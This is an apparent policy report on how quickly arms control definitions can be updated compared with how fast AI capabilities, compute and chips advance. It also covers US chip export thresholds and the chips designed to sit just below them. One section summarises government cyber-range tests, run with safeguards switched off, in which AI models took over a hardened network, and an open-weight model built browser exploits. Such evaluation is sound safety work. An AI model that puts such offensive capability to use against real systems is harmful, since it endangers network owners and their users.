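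The list was out of date again within eleven weeks. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not in any of the schedules, although its structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Using it was still illegal, because the convention prohibits any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. The schedules determine only what states must report and open to inspection, which limits the harm when a chemical is missing from them.

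Listing these chemicals also cost industry very little. The Australian foreign ministry's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* reports that officials found no past or present interest in making or using them in Australia. Companies were not asking governments to keep the new entries narrow, but they would seek similar limits if governments lowered a threshold for AI chips or training compute.

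### New START's commission

Some treaties give a standing commission the power to adjust details. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, made up of American and Russian delegations, normally met twice a year. If both sides agreed, it could change the treaty's protocol and annexes without a vote in either legislature, provided that the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations." The protocol contained the treaty's definitions, so the commission could correct a definition, but it could not use this power to bring a new class of weapon under the limits.

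Either country could ask the commission to discuss what the treaty called a "new kind of strategic offensive arm." In March 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. American officials wanted to discuss them, but Russia maintained that the treaty did not cover them, and the two sides never agreed to add them. They also failed to settle a Russian complaint about how the United States had converted some bombers and submarine missile launchers so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits.

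The delegations planned to meet in Cairo on November 29, 2022, but Russia called off the session the day before, and the commission could do little without both sides. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. By then the dispute was mainly about the war in Ukraine.

The two governments had been much quicker in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) records that the Biden administration announced its support for a five-year extension of New START on January 21. The extension took effect on February 3, two days before the treaty would have expired. The 2010 text already included this option, so the Senate did not have to vote again. The parties could use it only once, and it changed only the expiry date, to February 5, 2026.

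### The ABM Treaty: which missile defenses count?

The parties can also agree on what a treaty means without changing its text. The United States and the Soviet Union did so several times under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most American complaints about Soviet compliance concerned ambiguous cases, which the two governments resolved with agreed statements. In the 1990s they tried the same method on a much larger question.

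The treaty restricted defenses against "strategic" ballistic missiles, the long-range weapons that each side aimed at the other. It did not limit theater missile defenses, which protect troops or a region from shorter-range missiles, but it prohibited giving them the ability to counter strategic ones. The treaty did not define a strategic missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* details the talks that followed and explains how the missing definition became a problem.

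In 1972 the two sides understood strategic missiles to be those covered by a companion agreement on offensive weapons. For land-based missiles, this meant a range of at least 5,500 kilometers. For missiles on submarines, which could sail close to their targets, the negotiators counted vessels and launchers without setting a minimum range. Some Soviet submarines carried a missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers, so the treaty could arguably cover a defense against any missile with a longer range.

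By the 1990s both countries had retired their older submarine missiles, while China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers. The implied limit of 1,400 kilometers, which the negotiators had never written down as a threshold, was now far too low to identify a strategic missile, but it could still restrict defenses against regional ones.

American interest in theater defenses grew after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. In late 1993 the Clinton administration took the question to the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission. It proposed that an interceptor, a missile that destroys incoming missiles, should count under the treaty only if it had proved able to destroy a target flying faster than 5 kilometers per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7 kilometers per second.

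Russia wanted a stricter rule, limiting both the target and the interceptor to 3 kilometers per second. It also objected to judging a system only by its tests, since the United States could build an interceptor capable of stopping Russian missiles and never test it against one.

The US Army's THAAD interceptor, which flew at about 2.8 kilometers per second, would have met Russia's proposed speed limit, but the interceptors the US Navy was considering would have exceeded it at 4 to 4.8 kilometers per second. In 1994 American negotiators offered to accept the limit for land-based systems if the United States could test faster naval ones up to six times a year. Republicans won control of Congress that November and demanded that the talks stop, and the administration went back to seeking a limit only on the target's speed.

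In November 1995 the two sides agreed on a framework for the slower interceptors. They remained at odds over the faster ones until Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki in March 1997. On September 26 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements:

- A theater defense with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometers per second would fall outside the treaty's limits, provided that nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometers per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometers.
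- The same limits on targets would apply to tests of faster interceptors, but each country would judge for itself whether such a system complied with the treaty. The parties also banned space-based interceptors for theater defense.

The figure of 3 kilometers per second therefore separated two sets of rules, though some critics misread it as a speed limit. Five of the six main American programs fell below that speed. The sixth, a naval system, was faster, but the United States had decided in its own review that the system complied.

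Some arms control analysts objected that an interceptor does not suddenly stop working when its target exceeds 5 kilometers per second. A system that could reliably hit a target at that speed would probably also have some success at 7. The negotiators were using test speed as a proxy for the ability to stop a strategic missile, and they had to set a sharp limit on an ability that varies gradually. Clinton and Yeltsin did not expect the limit to settle the matter permanently. In their Helsinki statement, in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), they acknowledged that the technology "continues to evolve" and promised further consultations.

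The agreements never took effect. The Clinton administration at first called them a clarification, which would not have needed the Senate's approval. But a 1994 law required Senate consent for any substantive change to the ABM Treaty, and in 1996 the administration conceded that the new dividing line was a substantive change. In March 1997 it agreed to submit the demarcation agreements to the Senate. It still hoped to avoid a vote on a related agreement naming the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty, but senators used their approval of the CFE flank rules to force it to submit that agreement too.

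The package was to enter into force together. Clinton decided to wait for the Russian parliament to approve START II, a treaty on nuclear reductions, before sending the agreements to the Senate. The parliament approved it in April 2000, but Clinton left office without sending them. President George W. Bush wanted a national missile defense, which the ABM Treaty prohibited, and he withdrew the United States from that treaty in June 2002.

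A faster procedure might have put the 1997 figures into force, but it would probably not have saved the ABM Treaty, since many Republicans opposed the treaty itself. The talks still show the risk of leaving definitions to later interpretation. Negotiators spent almost four years deciding which defenses the treaty covered, longer than the roughly two and a half years their predecessors had needed to negotiate it.

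### The Wassenaar lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a political agreement among 42 states, founded in 1996 to coordinate their controls on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. Any member can propose a change to the shared control lists. Experts discuss the proposals during the year, and the members approve changes by consensus at a meeting in December. The changes do not have to be ratified, and each government then updates its own export rules.

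The members have used this yearly cycle to keep up with advances in computers. In 2005 they set the speed threshold for controlling computers at 0.75 weighted teraflops, a measure based on trillions of operations per second. They raised it several times as ordinary machines improved, reaching 29 by 2017.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have corrected a definition that described what software does. In December 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", which can evade a computer's defenses to extract data or take control. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered the tools and information they exchanged to repair vulnerabilities. The members added exemptions for this work in December 2017. The correction took four years, which is slow for the software industry but much faster than the nuclear material amendment.

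Russia has remained a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it helps decide which technologies the other members should withhold from it. The members still update the control lists. According to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. More contentious items are harder to add. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions in 2025. The other members cannot easily remove Russia either, because it would not vote for its own expulsion, as an analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024) points out.

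Many members have therefore adopted controls without waiting for consensus. The United States began setting its own limits on AI chips in 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. In 2024 Britain, Canada, the United States and several others introduced similar controls on quantum computers, and the United States waived some license requirements for countries with equivalent rules.

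The European Union long based its common list on the international groups' agreements, but it now goes further. On September 14, 2026, the European Commission announced an update that included certain advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the update combined the groups' 2025 decisions with additional commitments EU members had accepted within Wassenaar. The Council and the European Parliament then had two months to examine it. The British government laid its own update before Parliament on November 3, to take effect on December 1, according to the official notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). European exporters therefore waited most of a year for rules that diplomats had settled in December 2025, even though the rules did not need ratification.

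### What counts as a technical change

How quickly a treaty can be changed depends largely on how much the change alters and whether one state can block it. All 30 CFE parties had to accept both the flank rules and the adapted treaty, and only the flank rules, the narrower change, succeeded. Russia could only delay changes to the chemical schedules, by eight months, but it has kept items off the Wassenaar lists altogether because members there cannot settle a dispute by vote.

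States seem willing to give up their veto only when they expect to lose little. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can outvote each other on the schedules because the schedules do not determine what is banned. Under the ABM Treaty, the line between theater and strategic defenses did determine what was banned, so Washington and Moscow each kept a veto and the Senate insisted on its own vote. The Clinton administration called the speeds and ranges that defined this line a clarification of the treaty, while its opponents in Congress called them an amendment.

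A threshold for training compute would probably cause a similar argument. Raising it tenfold would look like a technical change to one number in an annex, but it would decide which companies and armed forces had to comply. Wassenaar's members revised their computer threshold often, but they were relaxing a control that applied only to exports and that their own industries wanted relaxed. Tightening a limit on the AI that their own armed forces use would be much harder.

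The CCW has no quick way to change even a number. The technical annex to its revised protocol on mines requires a mine to give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as 8 grams of iron. Changing that figure would take a full amendment, which states would have to adopt by consensus and then ratify. A protocol on autonomous weapons would work the same way unless its drafters included a faster procedure, which would also need consensus. If the protocol's parties agreed on a correction at the review conference expected in late 2031, and ratified it as quickly as states ratified the 2001 change to the CCW's scope, it would take effect for the first of them in the spring of 2034.

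## How fast AI models, their costs and their chips change

The third premise of the argument against fixed definitions is that AI changes within months. New models do arrive that often. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But a new model does not necessarily change the quantity a treaty limits. Drafters might limit what a model can do, the computing used to train it or the speed of the chips it runs on, and these grow at very different rates. The evidence for those rates is also uneven, because a chip's data sheet lists its speed, while researchers have had to invent scales for ability.

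### Time horizons

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person a time *t*, and the model's 50% horizon is *h*, the chance of success is

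p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and in METR's original paper of 2025 it was about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

An average of this kind doesn't show how much a model's results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time and failed another third every time.

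In January 2026 METR enlarged its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend (METR 2026). The longest horizon of any model had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With the older set, the estimates were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so changing the tasks shortened both estimates by about a fifth.

The new set also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. Only 31 of its tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

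METR addressed this problem by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in an update published on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that this task length, or horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

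The doubling time seems more trustworthy than the horizons. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put every horizon off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analyst could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the doubling time.

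Doublings may also not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was under 4 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since then came from this easier range. But the growth continued beyond 30 minutes. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, reached 320 minutes. This is a doubling about every 3.7 months, close to the latest figure.

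The larger limitation for arms control is that METR's tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most have answers that a computer can check, and they do not include recognizing a camouflaged vehicle or steering a drone through smoke. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

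### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, places models on a common scale using their results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models tested on several of the same benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, which charts the scores, explains that only the distance between models is meaningful.

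According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above what the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. A line rising 14 points a year from the first reasoning model on Epoch's list, o1-mini at 136.6, would have reached about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly six months ahead of that line.

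Over the same few years, the time horizon has grown exponentially while the index has risen roughly in a straight line. Neither is wrong, because nobody knows how much improvement one more point or one more doubling represents. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Epoch also recalculates the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can shift older scores by a few points. That would be awkward for a treaty that relied on them.

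It is also hard to tell whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures, including its own index and METR's horizon, and found it mostly in programming and mathematics. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's scores on a similar index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). AI itself probably caused much of the increase, but METR had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the material METR found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the acceleration is real, today's rates are too low to use in planning a treaty that will apply in the 2030s.

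### Training compute, efficiency and price

Training compute is easier to define than ability because it is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For a language model, a common estimate is six times the number of adjustable values times the number of words or word fragments it trains on. Researchers can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of that time the chips spent doing useful work.

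Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) applied such methods to notable models released since 2010. The growth rate in its title has become harder to update because the leading companies now rarely publish the size of their models or their training data.

Bogaart and her colleagues at Epoch report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year. Training runs can grow faster than this only by taking a larger share of the world's chips each time. Their growth of four or five times a year therefore probably cannot continue for many years unless chip production speeds up.

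Developers also learn to do more with the same amount of compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer could match a given model a year later with slightly more than a third of the compute. Epoch AI has since applied a related method to its capabilities index, separating gains due to more compute from those due to better software.

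The average may be misleading for small models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. These improvements accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, against a supposed 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Efficiency has therefore improved much more slowly for small models than for large ones, and many weapons, including cheap drones, can carry only small models.

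Estimates of how fast prices fall vary even more. Cottier, Snodin, Owen and Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks*, tracked the cheapest model that could match a given benchmark score. They found that the price per word fragment fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of running a benchmark fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The lower figures are probably more useful here, because newer models often write far more text to solve the same problem, and the price per fragment doesn't reflect this. These declines apply only to abilities that already exist, and the newest models can remain expensive.

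### Chip generations

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, has presented a new design about every two years. The table gives each chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed used in US export rules. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. The figures are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds for 8-bit numbers.

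| Chip | Presented | TPP (approximate) | Gain over previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 5,000 | – |
| H100 | March 2022 | 15,800 | 3.2 times |
| B200 | March 2024 | 36,000 | 2.3 times |
| Rubin | January 2026 | 140,000 | 3.9 times |

Over the whole period, the speed of the newest design doubled about every 14 months. Customers get the chips later, because Nvidia needs several months to reach volume production. It planned the first Rubin deliveries for the second half of 2026. The company has also moved to a yearly schedule by selling improved versions, such as the B300 in 2025, between the main designs.

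A single speed figure doesn't show where a chip's gains come from. The B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package, so its speed per square millimeter is only about 15 to 20% higher than the H100's. Rubin is almost four times as fast as the B200 with 8-bit numbers, but only about 1.8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers. Bogaart and colleagues point out that chips can improve much more at running finished models than they do in operations per second, because their output also depends on factors such as how quickly they can fetch data from memory.

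Chinese companies have followed a slower path. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it began shipping in quantity in 2025, has a TPP of about 12,000, somewhat less than Nvidia's H100 of 2022. In September 2025 Huawei announced a roadmap with a new generation roughly every year:

| Huawei chip | Planned release | TPP (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 16,000 |
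| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 32,000 |

The Ascend 950 would be slower than the 910C, which joins two processors in one package. If Huawei keeps to its plan, the chip it releases in late 2028 would still be slightly slower than the one Nvidia presented in March 2024. Huawei compensates by linking thousands of chips together, which uses more electricity, so comparing single chips exaggerates its disadvantage. The gap in total computing capacity is still large. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

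### Breaking into a simulated network

Cybersecurity is one of the few military skills with dated public tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models try to break into them. The institute reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over its small, weakly defended test network.

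The AI Security Institute planted a weakness in its earlier cyber ranges for models to find. For its next range, Zero Energy, it built a company network with no planted way in and had the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defense agency, review the design. The aim was to test whether a model can find and exploit a route on its own, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that institute staff and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months on the network.

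| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

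The conditions favored the attackers. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the result does not mean a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. An armed force, however, might persuade or compel a developer to supply a model without safeguards. It could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

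Models thus went from first beating a weak network to reliably beating a hardened one in less than eight months. The two networks differ too much to calculate a yearly rate from this. But a test that took experts five months to build became obsolete during its first use, and a treaty that defined a dangerous cyber tool by such a test would have had the same problem.

### Slower gains on real work

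The writer Ramez Naam has made the most detailed public criticism of the benchmark trends. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how well models handle the work employees give them. For the same models at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best models available on September 1, 2026, Naam put the benchmark estimate at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that the models could be relied on 80% of the time only for work that takes a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

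Naam had to estimate many of the benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch index, which adds some error. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that are impossible as given. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, a model could never reach 80%, however short the tasks were. Naam answers this and other objections in an addendum. An error would have to be very large to close a gap of this size.

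The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The task length at which agents succeed half the time was therefore near the lower end of that range, while on METR's tasks it was about a working week, perhaps 10 to 20 times as long.

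OpenAI's data give less support to Naam's claim that real progress is much slower. In March the agents had completed 23% of those tasks. If success falls with task length about as steeply as it did in METR's original paper, the increase to 46% implies that the horizon more than tripled in seven months, doubling about every four months. This calculation is rough, and employees may have changed what they asked the agents to do. However, Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. Both can be true if the models are succeeding at harder work without becoming much more dependable.

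Tests by outside researchers also show that high scores do not guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

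The 80% figures are more relevant to armed forces than the 50% ones, but even 80% reliability would be far too low for choosing targets. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability, but nobody has measured it.

### From release to military use

An armed force has to buy a newly released model, connect it to secure networks, test it and train people to use it before it has any military effect. How long this takes depends mostly on whether the model also needs new hardware.

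The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in June 2025 that major American weapons programs take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. Upgrading the computers in an existing weapon can also be difficult. The Pentagon refused delivery of new F-35 fighters for a year from July 2023 because software for the jet's new processors was not ready. When it began accepting them again, the jets had a reduced version of the software that was suitable only for training.

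Software for analysts has moved much faster. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, and analysts in the Middle East were using its first algorithms that December. In November 2024 Anthropic and the data company Palantir announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 models on a classified network, eight months after Claude 3's public release. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make new models available to its users within 30 days of their public release. The 30-day limit was a target, and a model that drafts documents needs much less testing than one that controls a weapon.

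War shortens the cycle further. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the hit rate of American GPS-guided Excalibur shells fell from about 70% when Ukraine first used them to 6% six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Patt estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine was at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. Drone makers on both sides respond by changing radio frequencies and control software, often within weeks and in direct contact with the units that fly the drones.

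Some of those updates contain AI. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that drones hit their targets 10 to 20% of the time under manual control and 70 to 80% with automatic guidance. This guidance keeps a drone on its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. It runs on a small, cheap computer aboard the drone and does not need a large model like GPT-6.

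Ukraine's experience therefore supports the premise that military AI can change within months. The changes there depended on how quickly soldiers and engineers could adapt fairly ordinary software, and hardly at all on the progress in the largest models that benchmark trends show. In peacetime, the F-35 is a better guide to how fast complex weapons change. Cyber operations may come closest to the pace of the models themselves, because an attacker can run a new model on existing computers without building anything.

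A weapon's purchase date is also a weaker guide to its abilities than it used to be. A drone delivered in 2024 can receive new guidance software in 2026 without any visible change. Long procurement delays therefore slow the spread of new airframes and processors more than they slow changes in what existing ones can do.

### Rates of change

The yearly figures below assume steady growth within each period. A multiplication sign marks growth and a division sign a decline.

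| Quantity | Period | Doubling or halving time | Change in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success, long-run trend | 2019–2025 | 196 days | × 3.6 | METR |
| Time horizon at 50% success, latest estimate | To November 2026 | 3.6 months | × 10 | Faisal |
| Top score on the Epoch index | Since September 2024 | – | + 14 points | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading models | 2010–2024 | 5 to 6 months | × 4 to 5 | Sevilla and Roldán |
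| Compute needed for fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 8 months | ÷ 2.8 | Ho and colleagues |
| Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | To 2025 | 4 to 5 months | ÷ 5 to 10 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| New AI computing capacity per quarter | Since 2024 | 9 months | × 2.5 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| TPP of Nvidia's newest main design | 2020–2026 | 14 months | × 1.8 | Nvidia's specifications |

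## US limits on AI chip exports since 2022, and the chips built to fit under them

No treaty yet sets a numerical limit on AI, so US export controls are the closest available test of whether such a limit can last. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes these controls, has used measures of chip performance to decide which AI chips companies need a license to sell to China. BIS can change these measures without a vote in Congress or the consent of any other government, and it has done so repeatedly. Chip designers have often responded with a product just below the new threshold.

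### TPP and performance density

BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP) and a companion measure, performance density. The formulas appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Chip makers count this step as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Longer numbers take more work to multiply, so the formula gives them more weight. The applicable die area is the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's processing silicon that has modern, three-dimensional transistors.

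Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its H200 chip, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not count this shortcut, which leaves about 989.5 trillion. That figure already counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same. The processor covers 814 square millimeters, so its performance density (TPP divided by area) is about 19.4.

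Officials can calculate both measures without testing the chip. They use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and if a chip's TPP varies with bit length, they use the highest TPP.

### October 2022: arithmetic and links between chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its first limits on AI chip exports on October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It wanted to restrict China's use of advanced computing for military planning, autonomous systems and the design of nuclear weapons and missiles. It could not measure those uses, so it used two technical proxies. A chip needed an export license, which BIS would normally refuse, if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS later named total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

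Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Fortune (2023) gives this as the reason for the limit on transfer rates. The two thresholds closely matched Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, which had a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 GB/s.

The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by staying below either one. Nvidia's A800 had the same TPP as the A100, but Nvidia slowed its links to 400 GB/s. The company had known roughly what to expect since August, when the government restricted the A100 and the newer H100 by letter. According to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*, Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, around the time BIS published the rule. Nvidia confirmed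 the chip on November 7, a month after BIS announced the rule. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) described it as the first reported American chip made for China to follow the new rules.

The H800 followed in early 2023. Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China* cites a Chinese industry source who put its transfer rate at about half the H100's. The actual rate was 400 GB/s, compared with 900 for the H100. The H800's TPP was the same as the H100's and more than three times the threshold. Chinese designers made similar changes. Biren, a Shanghai company that relied on a Taiwanese manufacturer, lowered the advertised transfer rate of its BR100 chip from 640 to 576 GB/s.

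The H800's slower links were a modest obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which was close to the best American models when it appeared in December 2024. Its engineers reorganized the work so that the chips exchanged less data and kept calculating while they exchanged it. This took unusual skill, so the limit probably hindered less capable companies.

### October 2023: density replaces links

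A year after the first rule, BIS concluded that chips outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced on October 17 that it would drop the limit on links and add one on performance density, to "preempt future workarounds." A data-center chip now needed a license if it had either

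- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The change covered the A800 and H800, which, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) noted, had been just outside the earlier limits.

The density limit blocked a workaround that nobody had yet tried on a large scale. A designer could have divided an A100 into three smaller chips, each with a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. A customer who bought all three would have had the computing power of an A100. But each chip's density would still have been about 6.04, the same as the A100's, so the new rule would have covered them.

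The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a lower tier for somewhat weaker data-center chips. The tier began at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 3.2. Exporters could sell these chips to China if they notified BIS first and BIS did not demand a license within 25 days.

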